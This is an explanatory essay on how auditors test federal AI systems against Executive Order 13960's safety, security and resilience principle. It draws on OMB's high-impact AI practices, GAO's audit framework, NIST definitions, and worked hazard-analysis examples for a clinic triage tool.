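# Auditing AI systems against the "safe, secure and resilient" principle: harm, resilience and safeguards

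## The principle and how auditors turn it into checks

Governments and companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted lists of principles for it, which usually include safety and security. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) sets out how civilian US federal agencies should design, buy and use AI, and requires their AI to be "safe, secure, and resilient". An audit against this principle is an independent examination of whether a particular use of AI meets it. The principle is a single sentence without definitions or a pass mark, so auditors have to build most of their checks from other documents.

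### Executive Order 13960

The order, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2020, contains nine principles. AI should be lawful, its benefits should clearly outweigh its risks, and it should be accurate and reliable for the use its developers trained it for. Experts and users should be able to understand it, particular people should be responsible for it, and agencies should monitor it, disclose it and answer for it. The fourth principle requires only that agencies ensure "the safety, security, and resiliency of their AI applications", including resilience against "systematic vulnerabilities, adversarial manipulation, and other malicious exploitation".

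Two of the order's other principles affect how anyone would check this one. The "regularly monitored" principle requires agencies to keep testing their applications against all nine principles, and says they should have a way to switch off an application whose results no longer fit its purpose. The "accountable" principle requires agencies to enforce safeguards and to "monitor, audit, and document compliance" with those safeguards.

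Each agency must inventory its AI use cases every year (a use case is one particular use of AI for one purpose in one organisation). Under section 5(c), it must also review the AI it already runs for inconsistency with the order as part of that inventory. Within 120 days of finishing the inventory, it needs an approved plan to make each inconsistent application comply or retire it. It should then "strive" to carry out the plan within 180 days, as resources allow. This wording is weak, and under section 10 nobody gains a right to enforce the order in court, so the checking falls largely to the agencies and whoever audits them. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov, in *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*, put the 2025 inventory at 3,611 use cases in 56 agencies, up from roughly 2,133 in 41 agencies the year before.

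The order excludes the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, national security systems, research and development, and AI inside ordinary commercial products such as word processors. It covers AI that an agency buys from a vendor and AI that was already running in 2020.

Order 13960 appears to be still in force as of December 2026. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's 2023 AI order and then, in an order published in the Federal Register (2025), had officials review the policies that agencies had made under the revoked order. But the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) relied on Order 13960 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum better known as M-25-21. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also cites Order 13960 as one of three legal grounds for the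 inventory. This doesn't formally prove that the order is still valid, but an administration that had dropped it would probably not keep making agencies report under it.

### What an audit is, and who does it

Federal auditors follow *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book. It is published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body. The 2024 revision applies to performance audits (audits of how well a programme works, rather than of its accounts) that begin on or after 15 December 2025.

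The product of an audit is a set of findings, and a finding traditionally has four elements. Graduate School USA, in *Audit Findings*, defines them roughly as follows:

- **Criterion:** the standard for judging performance, such as a legal requirement.
- **Condition:** the situation that the auditor actually found.
- **Cause:** the reason for the gap between the two.
- **Effect:** the actual or potential consequence of the condition.

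Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag suspicious claims, and nobody wrote an impact assessment before staff switched it on. The criterion is the rule that agencies complete such an assessment first, and without it the finding would be only the auditor's opinion. The condition is that no assessment exists. The cause, which the agency needs to know to fix the problem, might be that the programme office mistook the vendor's product documentation for an assessment. The effect is that nobody examined what happens to honest claimants whom the model flags, and no official accepted that risk.

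People often use "audit" for several related activities. A model evaluation measures how a model performs on a set of tasks. An auditor can use the resulting score as evidence, but can learn little from it about whether a given agency tested its own configuration or trained its staff. An inspection is usually quicker and narrower than an audit, covering a site, a programme or a single issue, and US inspectors general carry out inspections under separate standards. In certification, an organisation asks an outside body to confirm that it meets a published standard. The body grants or refuses a certificate and is less concerned with causes and effects.

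*Updating Government Auditing Standards* (GAO, 2024) lists the Yellow Book's users, who include GAO's own staff, inspectors general, state and local auditors, and the auditors of organisations that receive government awards. Inspectors general work inside the agencies they audit, but the law protects their independence. Outside firms work under contract. Agencies also have internal reviewers, and for the AI uses with the most serious consequences, OMB requires someone in the agency who took no part in developing the system to review its impact assessment. That reviewer is independent of the developers but still works for the agency, so an outside auditor would examine the review as a safeguard and not treat it as a replacement for the audit.

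### Why the principle needs translating

The fourth principle is hard to use directly as an audit criterion because no observable condition plainly meets or fails a duty to "ensure" safety. GAO considers criteria suitable when they are relevant, reliable, objective and understandable, and presumes that criteria prescribed by law, regulation or policy are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. An executive order would seem to qualify. But every system can cause some harm under some circumstances, so every system fails on a strict reading, while any agency with a security plan passes on a lax one. Two competent auditors with the same records could therefore reach opposite findings.

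Experts made much the same point at a forum GAO held in September 2020. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports one participant's warning that principles alone do not give auditors sufficient criteria for judging whether a system meets its objectives, and says the group treated principles as a starting point. The inventory duty in the same order is an example of an auditable rule, with a deadline, a format and a list of contents. When GAO audited agencies' inventories and related AI duties, it could make 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

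Auditors can apply the principle by working from it to a requirement, and from the requirement to a test. The principle states an aim. A requirement states what a particular body must do, preferably by a particular time. A test is a procedure that an auditor can carry out, and another could repeat, to show whether the body did it. For federal AI, most of the requirements are in M-25-21 and many of the tests are in GAO's 2021 framework.

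### The requirements in memorandum M-25-21

In its memorandum of 3 April 2025, OMB repeats the order's phrase, directing agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". It also sets binding minimum practices for what it calls high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. The definition also covers effects on privacy, access to housing, credit, jobs and government services, human health, critical infrastructure, and sensitive government assets. A use can be high-impact even if a human reviews the output. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* quoted an analyst who expected this single category to be easier to apply than the Biden administration's separate designations for safety and for rights.

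OMB also lists fifteen kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, control of vehicles, identification of criminal suspects, fraud detection in government services, and hiring. An agency official can rebut the presumption, but only in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

Agencies must follow seven practices for each high-impact use:

1. test the AI before deployment;
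2. complete an AI impact assessment;
3. monitor performance and adverse effects;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
7. take feedback from users and the public.

Pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, monitoring and the fail-safe matter most for the fourth principle. Tests must reflect the outcomes the agency expects in real use. An agency without access to a vendor's code, model or data still has to test, for instance by querying the service and observing the outputs. The impact assessment documents the purpose and expected benefit, the data, the potential effects on the public, the costs and the schedule for reassessment. It also includes the independent reviewer's comments and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. Monitoring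 continues after launch and must be able to detect changes in the system, its data or its surroundings. A fail-safe puts the system into a less harmful state when something goes wrong.

An authorization to operate is a senior official's decision, after a security assessment, to permit an information system to run. Accepting the risk of an AI use is a separate decision, so an agency that shows an auditor only the authorization has not shown that it accepted that risk.

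Agencies had 365 days, until early April 2026, to document these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely discontinue the AI functionality. This requirement is firmer than section 5(c), which refers to plans and uses the word "strive". It is also narrower, because the memorandum applies to the AI function, not the whole information system around it. For example, a benefits office could keep its case-management software and turn off the component that scores claims.

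The practices have two exceptions, waivers and pilots. A chief AI officer may waive one or more practices for a specific application after determining in writing, from a risk assessment of that system in its context, that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, if the chief AI officer has certified them, if people can opt in or out where possible, and if the agency still applies the practices where practicable. Both exceptions are documented, so an auditor who finds a practice missing next looks for the waiver or pilot certification, and treats the missing practice as a gap if neither exists.

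No government-wide successor to M-25-21 seems to have appeared in 2026, but two agencies have issued policies that affect how it works. In August the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI which supports applicant evaluation or quality control before a job offer probably falls outside the high-impact category (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). Hiring is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so the argument has to depend on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for the decision. In October the Department of Homeland Security went further with its own directive. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer may waive any requirement in the directive, even the bans on prohibited uses, and that experts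 objected. An internal directive should not be able to loosen OMB's conditions for waiving the minimum practices, but it can remove stricter rules that an auditor would otherwise use as criteria.

An auditor therefore has to check whether the high-impact label was applied or withheld correctly before testing the system. FedScoop found that some agencies removed the label from uses around the April deadline. Without the label, the fourth principle still applies, because it covers every use within the order's scope, but the minimum practices do not. The auditor then has to find criteria elsewhere, such as the agency's own policies or technical standards.

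### The tests in GAO's framework

GAO's framework has 31 key practices in four groups: governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each practice, GAO gives questions to consider and audit procedures. In nearly all of the procedures, the auditor collects certain documents, reviews them against the practice, and interviews the people involved. GAO published the framework almost four years before M-25-21, so nobody designed the two to fit together, but they match fairly well.

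| Requirement in M-25-21 | Matching procedure in GAO's framework |
|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Collect the test methods and performance data. Judge whether the testing was sufficient to show that the system is robust. Ask who did it. |
| Impact assessment | Collect the risk management plan. Review how the agency identifies and mitigates risks, including those from vendors' software, and ask whether it set a risk tolerance. |
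| Monitoring | Compare the monitoring plan with the monitoring results and change logs. Check that staff followed the process and corrected what they found. |
| Human oversight and fail-safe | Collect the supervision procedures and test plans. Ask how far staff have followed the procedures and whether the system gives them accurate, interpretable information. |

The monitoring row includes a check for drift. Data drift is a change in the statistical properties of the inputs compared with the training data, and model drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and predictions. GAO expects an agency to decide in advance how much of each it will accept. An auditor can then compare the measured drift with the agency's own limit. A finding that drift exceeded that limit is much easier to defend than a general complaint that the model has become worse.

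GAO states that the framework does not specify an acceptable level of performance, because that depends on the use, and that it gives no specific criteria for assessing cybersecurity or privacy risks. The framework gives auditors a procedure, but they have to find the standard for passing elsewhere.

The gap is widest on resilience, even though attack is the one thing the fourth principle spells out. None of OMB's seven practices expressly requires an adversarial test, in which someone deliberately tries to make the system fail or misbehave. OMB lists adversarial manipulation among the sources of risk and requires monitoring to cover the security of the AI functionality, but testing before deployment need only reflect "expected real-world outcomes". That phrase could cover attacks, since a fraud detector will meet fraudsters, but an agency could defend a narrower reading. GAO's framework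 includes adversarial and stress testing as examples in a question about what testing, if any, the agency has done. An auditor who wants to report that an agency failed to test for resilience will usually need a further criterion, from a security standard or the agency's own policy.

On its own, the fourth principle leaves an auditor with three questions about any AI system. The first is whether the system can cause harm. The impact assessment is the first document to ask for, though an auditor cannot assume that it is complete. The second is whether anyone has tested the system for resilience. The auditor needs the test records, and needs to know whether the tests included attacks and failures as well as ordinary use. The third is which safeguards exist, such as monitoring, human oversight and fail-safes, and whether they work, which a written procedure alone cannot show.

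## What safe, secure and resilient each mean

Executive Order 13960 uses the words "safe, secure, and resilient" without defining them. The obvious place for an auditor to look for definitions is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. This guide to managing AI risks, written for organisations of any size and sector, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. "Safe" is one, and "secure and resilient" is another. The framework is voluntary, so an auditor can use it to interpret the order, but departing from it is a violation only if a law, a contract or the audited agency's own policy makes it binding.

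### NIST's definitions

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework's chapter on these characteristics, takes most of its definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international vocabulary of trustworthiness.

A **safe** system does not endanger people's lives or health, property or the environment when it operates under "defined conditions". A system can therefore be unsafe before it has hurt anyone. If an agency never wrote down its conditions of use, an auditor has nothing to compare the system with. If the agency defined them too narrowly, the system can meet the definition of safe and still be dangerous in actual use.

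A **secure** system prevents unauthorised access and use, and so maintains confidentiality (outsiders cannot read its information), integrity (they cannot alter that information) and availability (the system works when legitimate users need it). The security concerns NIST lists include adversarial examples (inputs an attacker crafts to make a model err), data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and theft of the model or its training data.

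NIST describes a **resilient** system as one that can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or that can keep its functions and structure through change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". It also describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. Withstanding an adverse event, losing function safely and recovering are different abilities, and a system can have one without the others. For example, a spare server may keep a service running through a hardware fault but won't restore a database that someone corrupted a month ago.

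NIST calls security and resilience "related but distinct", but also says that security includes resilience. Recovering from an attack is part of security, but resilience also covers events with no attacker, such as a storm or a supplier changing its data format, so it doesn't fit entirely inside security. An auditor who leaves resilience to the security team may find that nobody has looked at those events.

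### Accuracy, reliability and robustness

NIST puts accuracy, reliability and robustness under a different characteristic, "valid and reliable", which it treats as the base for all the others. People often cite these three as evidence of safety or resilience. The table applies all six terms to an AI tool that ranks emergency calls by urgency.

| Property | Meaning | Question about the call-ranking tool |
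|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Results are close to the true values | How often does it choose the urgency that experienced clinicians would choose? |
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | Does it work on every shift in ordinary use? |
| Robustness | Performance stays level in varied circumstances | Do bad phone lines or unfamiliar accents make the rankings worse? |
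| Safety | The system does not endanger people, property or the environment under defined conditions | Can a ranking leave a dying caller waiting? |
| Security | Outsiders cannot read, alter or disrupt the system | Can anyone outside the service see the calls or change the rankings? |
| Resilience | The system withstands shocks, loses function safely and recovers | If fake calls overwhelm it, do dispatchers take over in good order, and does it come back? |

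High accuracy doesn't imply safety, because some errors do more harm than others. If the tool ranks 10,000 calls with 99% accuracy, it makes 100 errors, and ten of those might be cardiac arrests ranked as minor. With 97% accuracy, it would make 300 errors. If all 300 were minor injuries ranked as urgent, the less accurate tool would probably be safer, at least until responding to those calls left too few ambulances for real emergencies. NIST says more generally that measurement should account for some failures causing greater harm than others.

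Reliability is also a poor substitute for safety. A tool can reliably meet its requirements and still rank every stroke too low if those requirements are wrong about strokes.

Robustness is the hardest of the three to separate from resilience. During a disturbance, a robust system's performance stays roughly flat, whereas a resilient system's performance may fall, provided the fall is safe and the system recovers. NIST blurs this distinction slightly by adding that a robust system should also minimise potential harm in unexpected settings. Still, a vendor that has only measured accuracy on noisy recordings has tested robustness and has no evidence about recovery.

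### The framework's revision

These definitions date from January 2023, and NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The definitions of safe, secure and resilient mention none of these subjects, so the definitions may well survive. But NIST could change more than the plan requires, so an auditor should record which version the audit used. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework under "Looking Ahead". The web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* describes version 1.0 as under revision and lists no new draft, although it announces an April 2026 concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure.

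NIST is developing its security guidance in separate documents. These include a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, on which NIST scheduled a workshop in January 2026, and an outline of AI-specific additions to its catalogue of security controls. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them, focused on agents (AI systems that take actions as well as producing text). Comments close on 18 December 2026. NIST is therefore developing detailed criteria for "secure" faster than for "safe", for which it mostly refers people to the standards of sectors such as transport and healthcare.

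The newest of these documents refer to "SI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that the order covers official communications and other non-statutory documents, uses the existing legal definition of AI for now, and does not require agencies to rewrite older documents. A new federal criterion for "SI systems" therefore applies to the same systems as one for "AI systems".

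### Cases where the properties come apart

An AI system can be secure but unsafe. Suppose a public health agency has a chatbot that answers questions about poisons. Nobody has broken into it, its data are intact and it is always available. But when a parent asks about a child who has swallowed drain cleaner, the chatbot recommends making the child vomit, which can burn the throat a second time. A penetration test, in which specialists try to break in, would not reveal this problem. Neither would the security assessment behind an authorization to operate, unless the assessors had also examined the advice. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) counts as incidents both attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

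The reverse case is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails and leaks its users' names and home addresses. If safety covers only the chatbot's advice, which is harmless, then it is safe but not secure. But if one of those users is hiding from a violent former partner, the leak endangers that user's life. Even without such a user, OMB's definition of high-impact AI includes significant effects on privacy, which NIST's definition of safety does not mention. I think it is better for an auditor to use the wider notion of harm, which includes privacy, when asking what the system can do to people, and to record the leak under security as well.

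The third case is a system at a waterworks that sets the chlorine dose from sensor readings. An attacker feeds it false readings, and it keeps running but doses the water wrongly. Under NIST's fuller description of resilience, this is a failure because the system should have degraded safely, even though it would count as a success if resilience were measured by uptime.

### Staying available or failing safely

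The waterworks should have stopped automatic dosing, but stopping is not always the safer choice. It depends on how harmful a wrong output is compared with no output. Let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong once a warning sign has appeared, *W* the harm from acting on a wrong output, and *S* the harm from stopping. If correct outputs do no harm, then stopping is better when

*p* × *W* > *S*, or equivalently *p* > *S* / *W*.

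The numbers in these two examples are invented. Suppose an infusion pump is delivering a painkiller into a patient's vein. A wrong dose could kill the patient (*W* = 100), while a short pause would cause some pain (*S* = 1). The pump should stop and sound an alarm once the chance of a wrong dose exceeds 1%. For the emergency call tool, *W* might be 25 for a bad ranking and *S* might be 20 for no ranking, because without one dispatchers would have to take calls in order of arrival. That tool should keep running until its rankings are more than 80% likely to be wrong.

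The answer depends on the surroundings. If dispatchers have a paper procedure and practise it, the harm from losing the tool might be only 5, and the threshold drops to 20%. The same pump can also need different fail-safes for different drugs. If it is giving a drug that holds up the patient's blood pressure, stopping may be nearly as dangerous as a wrong dose, so it might be better for the pump to sound the alarm and continue at the last rate a nurse confirmed.

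An agency will rarely have good numbers for *p*, *W* and *S*. It can still write down which state it considers less harmful and why, and an auditor can check that reasoning against how people use the system. OMB requires a fail-safe "where practicable", which leaves this choice to the agency.

### How others divide the ground

Singapore's AI Verify is a voluntary testing framework and software toolkit, which the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in 2022. Safety, security and robustness are three separate principles among its eleven. The EU's AI Act (2024) is binding law, and Article 15 sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and has thirteen principles. ETSI, a European standards organisation, based its technical specification TS 104 223 on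 the code.

| | Safety | Security | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | A characteristic of its own | Joined with resilience | Joined with security |
| AI Verify | A principle of its own | A principle of its own | Mostly under robustness |
| EU AI Act | Outside Article 15, mainly in the articles on risk management and human oversight | Article 15, as cybersecurity | Article 15, split between robustness (faults) and cybersecurity (attacks) |
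| UK code and ETSI specification | Largely out of scope | The whole subject | Part of security, for instance through recovery plans |

The differences affect which requirement a finding falls under. Article 15 covers accuracy as well as robustness and cybersecurity, and requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. An inaccurate benefits model could therefore breach Article 15, while under the US order the same fault falls first under the principle on accuracy and reliability. Article 15 is also more specific than the order about resilience. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and includes data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate.

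The EU has postponed these duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. Until the relevant date, an auditor can use Article 15 as a benchmark but cannot report a breach of it.

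The UK code is the narrowest of the four. The poison chatbot could meet all thirteen principles and still give the same advice, so an organisation that cites compliance with the code as proof that its system is "safe and secure" has at best shown that it is secure.

US federal bodies don't all divide these topics as NIST does, either. A framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, gives examiners separate components for operational resilience, cybersecurity and testing. A bank's auditor would therefore look for resilience evidence separate from the security file.

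### The argument for auditing one principle at a time

Organisations have practical reasons to audit this principle by itself and to divide it into questions about harm, resilience and safeguards. Each question needs different specialists, and a narrow audit is cheaper. The argument that such an audit is also sound has three premises:

1. Auditors can gather evidence on each question separately.
2. A failure on any of the questions is a reason to withhold approval.
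3. Passing on all of them supports the claim that the system is safe to use.

Harm, resilience and safeguards mostly need different evidence. Impact assessments and incident records bear on harm, recovery exercises bear on resilience, and logs show whether staff used a safeguard. Some records bear on more than one question, which is fine as long as nobody counts them twice. A bigger difficulty is that evidence goes out of date. In June, NIST (2026) presented a mathematical proof, extending the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, to support continuously monitoring and updating AI systems for security. If that approach is right, a pass on security needs a date and a plan for checking again.

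NIST gives some support for withholding approval from a system that fails this principle, since it describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". But it also says that the characteristics involve trade-offs and rarely all apply in every setting. A trail-finding chatbot without a recovery plan could go offline for a week and hardly anyone would suffer. Withholding approval can also do harm if staff then go back to a worse method. Failing the principle is therefore a reason to withhold approval, but other reasons can outweigh it. This weaker premise is enough to make a single-principle audit useful for stopping systems that aren't ready.

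I expect most of the trouble to come from the claim that passing every part supports safety. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system and that accidents can arise from interactions between components that all work as specified. One example is a chemical reactor controlled by a computer. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every setting unchanged and sound an alarm. One day, the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, just after it had added catalyst to the reactor and started to increase the cooling water. It froze the settings and sounded the alarm. Because the cooling stayed low, the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. The software had followed its requirements,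 and freezing the settings would have been reasonable at most other times.

The same thing can happen in an office. Take a benefits agency that receives 1,000 claims a day and uses a model to flag 5% of them as suspicious. Five reviewers, each working eight hours, have 48 minutes for each of the 50 flagged claims. Auditors look at the parts:

- The harm assessment concludes that few honest claimants lose money, because reviewers correct most wrong flags.
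- A load test shows that the software can process 6,000 claims a day.
- A sample from an ordinary month shows that the reviewers do catch most of the errors.

Then a hurricane brings 5,000 claims a day. The software handles the load, as the test predicted, and flags 250 claims a day. The reviewers now have under ten minutes for each and start approving flags without reading the files, so honest people lose payments just when they need them. Every part passed its check, but the software's resilience overwhelmed the safeguard because the software kept producing flags faster than the reviewers could examine them.

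The load test should have included the reviewers, as a defender of separate audits could point out. But that would test resilience and safeguards together, so the audits would no longer be separate. A better defence is that the third premise uses only the word "supports". Three passes rule out many ways for a system to fail, and so make it more likely to be safe. How much more likely depends on how much of the remaining risk comes from interactions. That share may be small for a simple tool with one user, and is likely to be larger for a system that connects several models, vendors and groups of staff. NIST warns that "addressing AI trustworthiness characteristics individually will not ensure AI system trustworthiness".

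Auditors can meet much of Leveson's objection and keep the three questions by tracing each hazard through all of them. In the benefits office, the hazard is that a wrong flag stops an honest person's payment and nobody reviews it properly. On harm, the auditor asks who would lose the payment and for how long. On resilience, the auditor has to test the system with more claims and with the reviewers taking part. On safeguards, the auditor asks how long the queue can get before the review stops working, and what happens then.

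Suppose the agency responds by adding a fail-safe that provisionally pays all flagged claims once more than 100 are waiting. This protects honest claimants in a hurricane, but it also gives fraudsters a reason to submit enough fake claims to trigger it. An auditor would miss this problem by checking only that a fail-safe exists, but would find it by tracing the hazard back to the question of attack. Tracing hazards this way covers only those that someone has thought to list, so it depends heavily on how the agency or the auditor finds them.

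## Can the system cause harm?

To judge whether a system can cause harm, an auditor asks who could get hurt, in what way, how badly and how often. The auditor checks the answers in the organisation's impact assessment, looks for hazards it leaves out, and then tests the system or examines tests others have run.

Suppose a federal clinic receives 100,000 messages a year from patients through its website. An AI tool marks each message as urgent or routine. Nurses answer urgent messages within an hour and routine ones within three working days.

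### Hazard, exposure, severity and harm

A **hazard** is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. One hazard at the clinic is that a message describing a heart attack sits in the routine queue. **Exposure** is how many people are in that situation, and for how long. **Severity** is how bad the damage would be. **Harm** is the damage that actually happens, such as a patient's death.

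With invented numbers, suppose 500 messages a year describe an emergency and the tool marks 4% of those as routine. The hazard then arises 20 times a year. If half of these patients call an ambulance anyway, ten remain exposed. If one in five of those ten suffers a lasting injury, the clinic should expect about two such injuries a year:

500 × 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.

At this rate, the clinic has a 37% chance of seeing no injuries in the first six months, so a clean incident record is weak evidence that a new tool is safe. The hazard arises ten times as often as the injury, and an auditor can look for it directly, for instance by checking which patients in the routine queue went to an emergency department soon after writing. Separating the factors also helps identify different ways to prevent injuries. A better model would reduce the 4%, but a notice telling patients with chest pain to call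 an ambulance might prevent as many injuries without any change to the model.

Harm can come from malfunction, misuse or overreliance. The tool malfunctions when it gives a wrong output to someone using it as intended, and it is misused when someone uses it for a purpose its owner did not intend. For example, a patient might learn that writing "chest pain" gets a quick reply about a prescription, and doing so delays the nurses' response to real emergencies. Misuse of general-purpose AI can be much worse. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February to launch a widespread attack on poorly protected devices.

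Overreliance means trusting the tool more than its performance justifies. The clinic's nurses might stop glancing through the routine queue because the tool is nearly always right. Improving the tool can make this worse, because people stop looking for errors when they rarely see any.

An auditor should also look for harm from what the system fails to do. OMB's description of AI risk includes cases where an application "silently declines to take an action". Staff complaints will tend to reveal the less dangerous kind of error, because a message wrongly marked urgent annoys a nurse, who may report it, while a message wrongly marked routine waits unnoticed.

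### Harm compared with what?

Whether two injuries a year justify switching the tool off depends on how well the clinic handled messages before it bought the tool. Suppose nurses used to read messages in order of arrival, and 60 of the 500 emergency messages each year waited too long, compared with 20 now. Switching the tool off would then probably injure more people than keeping it on.

OMB requires agencies to make this kind of comparison. The impact assessment must compare the expected benefit with "existing agency processes" and cover the potential impacts of both using and not using AI. Agencies often call the old process slow or inconsistent without having measured it. An auditor can reconstruct a baseline by sampling messages from before the launch, asking clinicians to mark the emergencies, and looking up how long each one waited. The same clinicians should also mark a sample from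 after the launch, without knowing which period each message comes from. Otherwise, the two figures may differ only because different people judged the messages.

Total harm can fall while harm to one group rises. Perhaps six of the old 60 delayed messages came from patients who write poor English, but 15 of the new 20 did. The clinic as a whole would then be safer, but those patients would be worse off, and the auditor should report both.

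The tool should also be compared with any other options the clinic has, such as hiring another nurse for the same price or adding a simple rule that sends every message containing "chest pain" to the urgent queue. A favourable comparison doesn't excuse a missing safeguard, because a high-impact tool is still subject to the minimum practices even if it does better than the old process.

### Re-performing the high-impact determination

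The minimum practices apply only to high-impact uses, so an auditor should check the agency's determination of whether a use is high-impact. To re-perform the determination, the auditor makes it again from the evidence and compares the result with the agency's.

Most disputes will be about the words "principal basis", which OMB does not define. The memorandum refers to "a" principal basis, so one decision can have several. Under the memorandum, AI can also be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the decision, as with a spelling checker in the nurses' software.

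The presumption for listed uses covers patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, but the list's introduction refers to AI that already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. An agency could therefore argue that the presumption never applied to its tool. OMB still requires the agency to put that argument in writing, like any other rebuttal, and to publish a summary where the law allows.

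The most natural way for the clinic to avoid the label is to argue that the tool merely assists, because a nurse reads every message and decides what to advise. Under the memorandum, human oversight alone doesn't settle the matter. The clinic can make a better argument that the nurse's own judgement is the real basis for the decision. An auditor can test this claim about how people work in five steps.

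1. **Name the decision.** The clinic has named the nurse's advice. But the tool also settles how long each message waits, and no human makes that decision at all. For a patient having a heart attack, the wait may matter more than the advice.
2. **Find out what the human has to go on.** A nurse who sees the full message and the patient's history can form an independent view. A nurse who sees only the tool's one-line summary can't.
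3. **Test whether the human corrects errors.** A high rate of agreement proves little, because competent nurses will agree with a tool that is usually right. The auditor could instead put 200 past messages into a practice queue, deliberately mislabel 40 of them, and ask nurses to sort them. If the nurses correct 36 of the 40, they are using their own judgement. If they correct eight, the tool is in effect deciding.
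4. **Judge the effect of the decision.** A delay of three days in treating a heart attack is plainly a significant effect on health.
5. **Compare the answer with the agency's.** If they differ, the auditor looks for the cause, such as an official who considered the nurse's advice and overlooked the wait.

The memorandum sets no percentage at which influence becomes "principal", so people can honestly disagree about step 3. At this clinic, step 1 is enough because the tool alone determines the order in which nurses read the messages.

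### Two ways to analyse hazards

The label shows which rules apply but not what could go wrong. To identify what could go wrong, an agency needs a hazard analysis, and an auditor needs to know how to find gaps in it. Two common methods of hazard analysis have opposite starting points.

**Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)** starts from the parts of a system. US military engineers developed it in the 1940s, and manufacturers use it widely. The team lists the parts, how each could fail, and the effect of each failure. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to notice in time). Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. The team deals with the worst failures, then scores them again.

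| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Marks a heart attack as routine | Patient waits up to three days | 10 | 3 | 8 | 240 |
| Intake form | Drops an attached photo | Nobody sees an infected wound | 7 | 5 | 4 | 140 |
| Alarm | Does not sound for an urgent message | Nurse responds late | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Queue display | Shows a message twice | Two nurses call the same patient | 2 | 6 | 2 | 24 |

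The scores are only rankings, so a severity of 10 isn't twice as bad as a 5, and multiplying them can put failures in the wrong order. A nuisance that scores 4, 5 and 5 has a product of 100, while the silent alarm, which could kill someone, has only 54. An auditor should therefore read every row with a high severity, whatever its product. FMEA also tends to consider one failure at a time, and it misses harm that occurs when no part has failed.

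**System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** is a four-step method that starts from the losses people want to avoid. It comes from Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in which every component worked as specified.

First, the team names the losses and the hazards that lead to them. For the clinic, the loss is a death or injury that earlier care would have prevented. The hazard is that a patient with an emergency is waiting and no clinician knows.

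Second, the team draws a diagram of the control structure, showing who or what directs whom and what information comes back. A manager sets the nurses' working hours. The tool directs the nurses' attention by labeling messages. The nurses advise patients, and the website also sends each patient an automatic reply. Information comes back when patients write again or nurses correct a label. A missing arrow in the diagram is often a clue to how harm could occur. Here, the tool gets no information about when nurses are on duty.

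Third, the team asks how each control action could be unsafe. The table shows STPA's four standard possibilities for marking a message as urgent.

| Possibility | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|
| The action does not happen | The tool leaves a heart attack in the routine queue |
| The action happens and creates a hazard | The tool marks so many minor complaints as urgent that nurses can't reach the real emergencies |
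| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The tool marks a message as urgent at 6 p.m. on Friday, after the nurses have gone home |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The patient adds a line about a prescription, and the tool changes the whole conversation to routine |

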